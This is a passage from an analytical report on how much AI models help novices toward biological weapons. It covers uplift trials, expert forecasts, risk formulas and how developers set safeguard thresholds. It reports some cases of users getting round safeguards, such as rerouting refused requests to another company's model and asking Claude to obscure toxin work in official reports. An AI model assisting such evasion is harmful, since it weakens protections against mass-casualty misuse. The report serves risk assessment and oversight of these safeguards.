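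Success was also concentrated in a few people. Nine people in the internet-only group produced the virus, and five of them also completed the cloning task. We would expect about two to have done both if success at one were unrelated to success at the other. The overlap is partly because people who left early were counted as failing every task, but ability probably mattered too. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning did better at cell culture, while small differences in previous biology experience had no detectable effect. The average result for all novices may therefore be a poor guide to how the most capable ones would perform, and they are the most likely to succeed at something dangerous.

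Evidence that tacit knowledge is a low barrier does not show that AI provides uplift. If novices can learn a technique from free videos, a model helps them less, as in Anthropic's pilot. The risk from novices may then be higher than people thought, but much of it would exist without AI.

### How far the result carries over to real attempts

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Active Site simplified some tasks, especially cloning. Because the tasks were separate, a faulty product from one did not affect the next. The success rates therefore probably overstate what novices could do alone. It is less clear which way these differences bias the estimate of uplift, because a model might help a great deal with finding suppliers, or hardly at all.

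Other features of the trial may have understated how useful the models could be. Participants could use them only during study hours and had eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's earlier threshold allowed for a year. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. METR notes in its post that people may take time to learn to get the most from a model, and that outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful.

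It's uncertain how much participants would have gained from better practice with the models. Those who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the estimate for heavier use was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. People may also have used the models more because they were struggling, which would hide a benefit. By week eight, people with models considered them less helpful than they had in week two, while people without models had become more confident that one would have helped.

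### The UK's work and the missing trial of newer models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has also studied people doing laboratory work. Hong and colleagues cite its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 among earlier hands-on studies, which they describe as rare and either very small, short or both. According to Hindustan Times, the institute reported that month that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding does not show that people could carry out the protocols in a laboratory, since many participants in the Active Site trial had detailed instructions that did not work.

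No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. One reason is that these trials take a long time. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and the companies released four new frontier models during it. METR's post says that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run such a trial for each one. It recommends running one about every six months, with several models at once, to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. This would work only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once anyone can download the model.

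Money seems to be less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once the participants are in place. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Part of the lab's job is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, so it would be a natural place to run the next large trial.

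## Expert forecasts and reported cases of misuse

Even a perfect laboratory trial would show only how many people can complete a task, not how many would try to make a weapon or how much harm they would do. Developers and governments therefore estimate the probability of an attack by combining test results with expert judgement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, argues that a confident assessment of the risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way of testing it. It finds that existing studies are often speculative or limited in their methods.

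### From a test result to a risk estimate

A threat model becomes a calculation once someone puts a number on each of its parts. Suppose that 20 people without specialist training seriously attempt a biological attack each year. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a model, and a model doubles that chance. A successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is then about 0.2% without the model and 0.4% with it. Averaged over many years, deaths rise from 200 a year to 400, so the model adds 200:

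added deaths per year = people who try × chance of success without the model × (uplift ratio − 1) × deaths per successful attack

Nobody knows how many people would try. The model would add 2,000 deaths a year if 200 people tried and 20 if 2 people did. An uplift trial would show the same doubling in the chance of success in either case, so a developer couldn't determine which figure is right even from a trial large enough to establish the model's effect. If the chance of success without a model could also be ten times higher or lower, the model could add anywhere from 2 to 20,000 deaths a year.

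*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a calculation of this kind for a single scenario, in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation multiplies six factors. Righetti, who was later a senior author on the Active Site trial, considers the evidence good for how many people an epidemic might kill and how many have the relevant education and money. He considers it poor for how many of those with the education and money could make a virus, how many would want to, and how likely a release is to start an epidemic.

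He defines his AI scenario by the results of two experiments. In one, models enable an extra 10% of STEM graduates to produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, people using models write attack plans that judges score 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 study. The table gives his central estimates for three groups. The last column shows each group's approximate share of the total risk, calculated by multiplying his estimates.

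| Group | People with the means | Could make the virus (today → AI scenario) | Would try in a year, per million (today → AI scenario) | Share of risk (today → AI scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 70% → 18% |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 23% → 63% |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 8% → 19% |

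On these figures, most of today's risk comes from a small number of trained biologists, but if a model crossed the novice threshold, most of the risk would come from graduates. This supports the developers' decision to set the threshold at help for novices, but the result depends on the factors with the poorest evidence. The estimates also assume that twice as many people without PhDs would try once AI could help them. No uplift trial measures this increase, and without it the estimated risk in the AI scenario would be about two-fifths lower.

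Overall, Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. His 90% intervals run from 0.02% to 1.4% today and from 0.15% to 13% in the AI scenario. Most of the uncertain factors are the same in both calculations, so if he has overestimated how many people would try, both figures are too high. The size of the increase relative to today is therefore less uncertain than either figure, and the large overlap between the intervals doesn't mean he is unsure whether the risk would rise. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

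The calculation also helps in deciding how persistent a novice to plan for, which the frameworks leave open. Righetti estimates that, of attackers willing to work for a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. He bases this mainly on past terrorist plots and an expert survey, with a rough check against how long people keep up diets and gym memberships. If he is right, the person in Anthropic's earlier threshold, who had up to a year, is unusually determined, and a model would add much more risk by helping people who would otherwise give up after a few months.

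### What experts forecast, and what they based it on

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%.

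The institute then asked how this would change if models reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on VCT, the benchmark on troubleshooting laboratory work. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants didn't expect a model to match that team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

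The 1.5% figure is the experts' opinion of what a high VCT score would mean for the risk, so it isn't independent evidence that a high score is dangerous. If VCT overstates how much a model helps in practice, the forecast is probably too high. An expert who learned that o3 had passed could reasonably raise the risk estimate or decide that the test was easier than it had seemed, so the risk isn't necessarily 1.5% now.

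Part of the rise to 1.5% may also reflect AI abilities other than those VCT measures. An expert who expects a result in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it happening by early 2026 will probably infer that AI in general is advancing faster than expected, and may imagine other abilities arriving at the same time.

Another pair of answers suggests that the figures are fairly rough. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on a written test, even though it would be a far more alarming development. The experts may have thought that a model with such a high score would help trained people too. Or they may have been able to tell a higher risk from a lower one, but not 1.25% from 1.5%.

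With safeguards, the forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes almost nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that companies kept their leading models on their own servers and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The first assumption no longer holds very well, because Reflection AI found that models anyone can now download beat experts on VCT.

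Less precise questions tend to produce more agreement. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. An expert could agree with that whether they think the annual risk has risen from 0.3% to 0.4% or to 1.5%.

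### A forecast that met its outcome

Forecasts about epidemics are almost impossible to check, but the Active Site trial allowed forecasts on a related question to be checked. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices would complete the three core laboratory tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts and the ratio between them. The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups.

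| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of 12% for the internet-only group may have been about right, since a true rate of 12% would produce a result as low as the observed one about 9% of the time. The forecast of 27% for the group with models was clearly wrong. At that rate, we would expect about 21 of the 77 people to succeed, and only four did. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, four or fewer successes would happen less than 1% of the time.

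The virologists made the largest errors on both numbers, but their forecasts implied the smallest relative benefit from the models. They seem to have greatly overestimated how easily a beginner can learn their techniques. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups are uncertain, and Parry and colleagues found none of them statistically significant.

In the earlier study, experts underestimated how soon a model would match virologists on a test, but here they overestimated how much such models would help novices in a laboratory. The 1.5% risk estimate depends on how test scores translate into practical success, and the second error is a good reason to put less weight on expert judgement about that. That error doesn't show that the estimate is too high, since newer models may help more and an attacker may differ from the average participant.

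The forecasters changed their views of the overall risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, although o3 had by then met the condition that the earlier panel associated with a 1.5% risk. The panels and questions differed, but this suggests that the second panel did not think the VCT result had raised the risk fivefold. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

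The forecasters would react more strongly to a positive trial. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the forecast risk. They didn't expect such a result, and their median forecast of the success rate with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, but the forecasters had all just seen the same result and one another's answers, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right.

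### Five cases from Anthropic's users

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved plans to study changes that could make viruses more dangerous, one concerned how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two concerned toxins. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

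In all five cases, people got around Anthropic's ban on use in certain regions. In the first, an online platform served dozens of life scientists, and its developers built a system that sent requests to another company's model if Claude would refuse them. The grant application that led Anthropic to the platform described work planned at a military research institute. In the fifth, a researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports.

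None of this established that anyone wanted to build a weapon. Anthropic says of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or earlier warning of a natural pandemic. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that it is impossible to determine how the work was connected, if at all, to a state weapons programme. Investigators would need to know about the researchers' publications and funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. He said scientists might hide their identities because they were doing secret weapons work, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers. Military institutes also study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

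Some press coverage claimed more than this. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "potential plots", although it also reports that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. The word "blocked" in the headline is also only partly accurate. Anthropic closed the accounts it found, but its classifiers had stopped the original requests only in the first case, and users of that platform soon regained access. In the second, the classifiers restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The toxin research went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds.

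The cases show that some scientists at institutions of concern want American models enough to evade controls. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable examples, so they can't show how common dangerous research is. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude.

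The cases are also weak evidence about novices. These users already had training, colleagues and, in several cases, access to laboratories, all of which a novice lacks. Claude helped them with study plans, data analysis and grant applications. Nobody knows how well they would have done without it, and Anthropic judged the help in the second case to be limited and largely clerical. The cases are more relevant to the thresholds for helping experts, such as Anthropic's CB-2. Novices may have tried too, even though none are among the five. A novice who asked openly for help with a weapon would probably trigger the classifiers at once, and the attempt would not make a notable case study.

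### Why a lack of attacks proves little

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but we would expect that even if the risk had risen considerably. The chance of three years without a large human-caused epidemic is 99.1% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 95.6% if it is 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would lower their belief in the higher one from 50% to 49% after three years without such an epidemic, and to 44% after twenty. Models that outperform experts on virology tests have also existed for less than two years, and a serious attempt at an attack could take many months.

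Smaller and failed attempts would be more frequent and therefore more informative, but they may never become public. Righetti notes, for example, that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological weapons before it turned to a nerve agent.

The long record from before AI is more informative, at least about trained people. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. This suggests that very few people with the skills want to use them for attacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries instead about the potentially large number of malicious people who now lack the skills. The record can't show how many of them would try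 if a model made success more likely, because until recently they had little reason to.

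## How developers used the evidence and how much of it they share

Companies can't wait years for evidence before they release a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both first applied their stronger biological safeguards before the Active Site laboratory trial or Zhang and colleagues' study of novices had results. Anthropic did so when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the trial began. OpenAI did so that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, while the trial's participants were still at work. Zhang and colleagues published their study in February 2026.

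### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 covers ten kinds of biological evaluation. In one, people wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. In two others, experts probed the model for dangerous help. The remaining tests measured the model alone, including VCT, LAB-Bench, a set of long virology tasks, and questions about biological weapons.

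In May 2025, Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds, because the model's results had improved. Anthropic had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. It did not claim that this model had reached the threshold.

According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic called VCT saturated because models had passed the experts' average. They think this was a mistake, since even the best model was far from a perfect score. But the mistake probably made little difference, because once a model beats the experts, a developer can no longer use its score to rule out significant help.

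Anthropic also stated what result on a particular test would worry it, whereas Ho and Berg found no clear equivalent for individual tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But they note that even Anthropic was rather opaque about how it combined ten sets of results into one decision.

Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its safeguards. They do not consider the companies' tests strong evidence of danger from amateurs, but the tests left that danger plausible, and a precaution doesn't require proof.

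A precaution may be justified by little evidence. As a hypothetical example, suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do harm 50 times as great as the drawbacks of the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of that harm. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. A developer could think the model was probably harmless and still be right to add them. The argument depends on how large the drawbacks are, and they include the model refusing to answer legitimate research questions.

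### OpenAI and Google in 2025

OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI had published less about its tests than Anthropic. Ho and Berg counted four biological evaluations for o3 and o4-mini, the models OpenAI had released in April, compared with Anthropic's ten. One of OpenAI's four was an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The biological section for o3 and o4-mini was also shorter than the one for o1, although the newer models were more capable.

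Google DeepMind made a weaker statement in 2025, when a Gemini model set off its early-warning alert for biology. The company places such alerts below the threshold to leave time for a fuller assessment and precautions. The alert meant that the model might be close to the threshold or have already reached it.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported two internal and three external biological evaluations, most multiple-choice. As with OpenAI, outsiders could see that the company had run tests but not which results would have changed its decision.

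### The 2026 cards

The 2026 cards treat models as having crossed the novice threshold as a precaution, but they do not say that models have actually crossed it. In its summary of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help to novices, because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" in the same way. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, Anthropic says that it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold.

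*Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the position less cautiously than Anthropic does. It labels CB-1 "likely crossed" because the model can give specific, actionable information. Anthropic's later wording is a better guide to its own view. The notes also report that Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold, and more on overall risk, since its policy changed in February 2026.

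Anthropic has used similar reasoning for other models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it assumed CB-1 capabilities, judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5, and kept the protections it had used for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic used only automated tests, without experts or other human participants, because the model was not at the frontier. Haiku roughly matched or outscored Claude Sonnet 5 on four such tests, and Anthropic again assumed CB-1 capabilities.

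The list of Claude models with a CB-1 label is therefore weak evidence that any of them reached the threshold. Many have the label because Anthropic applied it as a precaution in 2025 and has extended it to each new model that performs about as well as an earlier one. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but if the first model did not help novices significantly, a later model of similar ability may not either, and it would still get the label.

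Anthropic does say definitively that Opus 5.5 has not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Experts who probed the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concludes that the model can't replace scarce human experts. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, so this conclusion depends heavily on the experts' judgement of its weaknesses.

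The last of these weaknesses also matters for the novice threshold, because novices are the users least likely to notice an error. The model may make fewer errors about known weapons than about new ones, but the finding is still a reason to doubt that a novice would benefit fully from the information Opus 5.5 can provide.

The decision about CB-2, the expert threshold, has become harder over time. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator thezvi described keeping that model at ASL-3 as "a non-trivial decision". By June 2026, Anthropic called its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 much less clear than those about earlier models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It has since given Opus 5.5 broader protections, which also restrict some legitimate biology research, even though it concluded that the model was below CB-2.

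OpenAI's wording varies by model. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training in biology, OpenAI says that its evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. Of these statements, this one comes closest to claiming that a model has crossed the novice threshold, but it describes evaluation results, while the threshold concerns how much the model would help a person. In August 2026, OpenAI returned to saying that it was "treating" GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High.

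### What a developer needs to rule out help for novices

To rule out significant help, a developer has to show that even the highest plausible estimate of uplift is too small to matter. In the main result of the Active Site trial, for example, the estimated ratio of success rates with and without the models was 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval reached 2.62. For the models and tasks in that trial, a developer could have ruled out a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling, even though the best estimate was no improvement. The frameworks give no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether this result would be enough to rule out significant help.

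The developer must also test what the model can do at its best. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, but it measures the safety of its models' answers at the lowest setting because most people use the models that way. Testers also can't tell what a model knows if it refuses to answer.

SecureBio had this problem when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the content filter, but the model still refused many of the longer tasks in one set, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining runs. The model sometimes declined a task and then offered part of the solution. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model and thought that its refusals probably limited the help available to novices, but they did not systematically test how easily someone could get around those refusals.

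For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version, which had no learned refusal behavior. Such a version is much more useful for a rule-out decision because a poor score is more likely to reflect a lack of knowledge. Outside testers can get one only from the developer.

A rule-out standard requires less evidence to add safeguards than to remove them. Four automated tests were enough for Anthropic to apply safeguards to Haiku 5.5. To release a similar model without them, it would need good evidence that the model gives novices little help. The common benchmarks can no longer provide that evidence because the leading models outperform experts on them. A large laboratory trial could, but the company would have newer models to consider by the time the trial finished.

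This arrangement partly addresses Ho and Berg's concern that a company might avoid the delays and restrictions that follow a worrying result by testing or reporting too little. If weak testing counts as a failure to rule out danger, a company gains nothing from it. But the company still decides when it has ruled the danger out, so the safeguard works only if outsiders can check that decision.

### Which tests the developers have in common

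In the table below, "shared" means at least two developers use the same test or have access to the same trial through a common funder. "Private" means a developer keeps all or part of the test's content to itself, and "unreported" means the developer's reported evaluations don't mention one. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta describe the position in June 2025, when Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies, which did not include Amazon.

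| Developer | VCT | LAB-Bench | WMDP | Own planning trials | Own unpublished tests | Laboratory trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | shared | shared | unreported | results public, marking scheme private | private | shared, plus its own pilot |
| OpenAI | shared | shared, in its own version | unreported | public, with GPT-4 | private | shared, plus a pilot with Los Alamos |
| Google DeepMind | shared | shared | shared | unreported | private | shared |
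| Meta | unreported | unreported | unreported | reported for Llama 3 | private | shared |
| xAI | shared | shared | shared | unreported | unreported | unreported |
| Amazon | not reviewed | not reviewed | not reviewed | not reviewed | not reviewed | shared |

The shared laboratory trial is Active Site's, which the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. The Forum lists every company in the table except xAI as a member. These companies therefore have a common source of evidence, but that doesn't show that they used it in a release decision.

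VCT is the most important piece of evidence the developers have in common. Google DeepMind has reported it under an earlier name, VMQA, and SecureBio ran it on OpenAI's models before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also lists an open-ended version of LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test that includes images.

Most of the shared tests measure what a model knows. The planning trials, which come closer to measuring how much a model helps a person, belong to individual companies. Ho and Berg give the example of o4-mini, which was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Nobody outside the companies could tell how well o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, because OpenAI had not run that trial and Anthropic had not published what others would need to repeat it.

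Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for chemical, biological and other weapons risks, but the only detail it gave was that the work included red-teaming. xAI had released no biological results by June 2025, although a draft of its framework said the company had "examined utilizing" four evaluations. xAI has since listed the three common benchmarks for Grok 4.6.

A private test is not always independent of the shared ones. *SecureBio*, a page of outside notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that SecureBio helped develop several of Anthropic's automated evaluations, including the long virology tasks. Two consulting firms, Deloitte and Signature Science, also worked on those tasks. Anthropic may therefore get similar results from VCT and one of its unpublished tests partly because SecureBio helped develop both.

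### The people and funders behind the studies

Besides their work on VCT, SecureBio's researchers helped write Zhang and colleagues' novice study and, with RAND, the reanalysis of the Active Site trial. Active Site had also chosen its models partly by their VCT scores. In its review of 2025, SecureBio (2026) describes turning such evaluations from separate projects into "something closer to an ecosystem", with more direct links to companies' safety systems.

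The developers are also connected to the Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which co-funded it with Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Each funder had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

Some people also have several roles. Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, and Jasper Götting, first author of the VCT paper, both gave feedback on Ho and Berg's review of the companies' tests. Zhang worked at Scale AI when the novice study appeared in February 2026 and has been at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times.

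None of this is evidence of bias. Few people know enough about both virology and language models to do this work, and their involvement may well make a study better. SecureBio has published the principles it follows to remain an independent evaluator. These principles build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

The results don't consistently favour one interest either. An organisation that warns about biological risk might be expected to prefer evidence of large uplift, and a company that sells models might prefer evidence of none. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit, while the novice study found a large one. SecureBio made the VCT, yet its own researchers reported in the reanalysis that models with high VCT scores had often given participants wrong advice.

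Overlap can cause a problem even when everyone is careful and honest, because people who use the same flawed instrument will make the same mistake. If VCT misranked models on how much practical help they give, developers who rely on it would misjudge their models, and Active Site might have left out a model that would have helped its participants more. The trial could not have revealed the mistake, because nobody in it used the omitted model. In this case the effect was probably small, since other benchmarks would likely have favoured the same leading models.

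### How much independent evidence six developers provide

When six companies all conclude that their models may help novices, it is tempting to treat this as six separate opinions. A standard formula from statistics shows how much less it could be worth. If *n* judgements are equally reliable and the errors in every pair have correlation *ρ*, then their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent judgements:

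*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

The correlation is 0 if the developers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make exactly the same error. Each developer's error can be split into a part that all of them share, for example because VCT is misleading, and an individual part. The correlation is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. If the shared part has four times the variance of the individual part, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8.

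| Correlation between errors | Independent judgements that six developers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | about 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

These correlations are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real correlation. It could be fairly low if the companies give most weight to their private tests, or high if they all rely on VCT and on similar assumptions about attackers. The formula also treats each developer's conclusion as a numerical estimate of the same quantity, but the companies assess different models and mostly report a category.

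The formula does show why more developers using the same tests would add little. At a correlation of 0.8, the judgements of even a hundred developers would be worth only about 1.25 independent ones, because averaging reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. A single new study that was as reliable as one developer's judgement, and whose errors were unrelated to the developers' errors, would raise the total from 1.2 to 2.2.

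The direction of a shared error also matters. If a common test makes models look too dangerous, every developer adds unneeded safeguards, and researchers face some unnecessary restrictions. If it makes them look too safe, all the developers may leave out safeguards at once, and none will have a different result to alert the others.

### Why common tests are still useful

If every company built its own tests, their errors would be less alike, but nobody could compare the results. Ho and Berg regard benchmarks as the only kind of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison between companies and over time. For example, TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% on VCT, between o3 and GPT-5.5. The companies' planning trials don't allow even this rough comparison.

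A common test also makes it harder for a company to choose a test that favors its model. Outsiders can notice if a company reports VCT for one release and omits it for the next, but not if it changes a test whose content they have never seen.

Sharing a trial also costs less. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so six such trials would have cost more than $11 million, while six companies splitting the cost of one equally would pay about $320,000 each. For expensive experiments on people, one large trial is usually much more informative than several small ones. If the companies instead divided the participants among six trials, each would have about 25 people, and even the full trial of 153 was too small to detect a doubling reliably.

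The developers could keep these advantages and still reduce the correlation. They could continue to report a common benchmark and pay jointly for large trials, while different groups designed the tasks, chose the models and analysed the data. If a second trial produced different results from the first, that would help reveal an error that all the existing tests share.

Government testing provides some evidence of this kind. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting.

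These findings are more worrying than the main result from Active Site. They don't directly contradict it, because writing a feasible protocol is only part of the work, and novices who succeed with a model might also have succeeded without one. The fivefold ratio is also hard to interpret without the two success rates.

Outside testing has limits too. Ho and Berg found that published government and third-party evaluations were infrequent, that some did not name the models they tested, and that testers might not get the latest models before release. A government report on unnamed models can inform general debate, but a company can't easily use it to make decisions about a particular release.

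### Whether Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will broaden the evidence

In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million more, in forms such as credits for using their models. Two-thirds of the announced total could come from companies whose models any uplift study would test.

The government describes the lab as an independent non-profit in a text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will contribute computing power, credits and access to its most capable relevant models, while Anthropic will contribute credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and look to provide access to its models. A scientific advisory committee will include people from universities, industry and charities, but the government has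 not yet published the details.

Company support of this kind doesn't necessarily make the lab's research unreliable. Any study of uplift needs access to the models, and credits are less flexible than cash because the lab can spend them only on the company's products. But a company that can withhold access has some influence over what the lab can study. The lab would be in a stronger position if the terms let it test versions of the models that don't refuse requests, choose its own questions and publish without the companies' approval.

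A more basic difficulty is that the lab's first tasks don't include measuring uplift, although part of its job is to prevent misuse. According to the text in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the lab will first work to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) likewise describes the lab's purpose as detecting and monitoring threats. This work could reduce the harm from an attack, but it wouldn't show whether a model makes an attack more likely.

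The same announcement may do more to improve the evidence by funding the AI Security Institute, which already tests models. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports an extra 120 million for the institute. The article gives its figures in euros, though the government's own are in pounds. Reid doesn't say how much of the money, if any, will go to biology.

The lab could afford a trial. The Active Site trial cost about £1.4 million at the exchange rate in Reid's article. A trial with four times as many people would have a good chance of detecting a doubling, and would cost less than £6 million even if every cost rose in proportion. That is under 6% of the lab's public money. For the new evidence to have different errors from the existing evidence, the lab would need to choose the tasks and models itself and have people outside the existing group of authors analyse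 the results.
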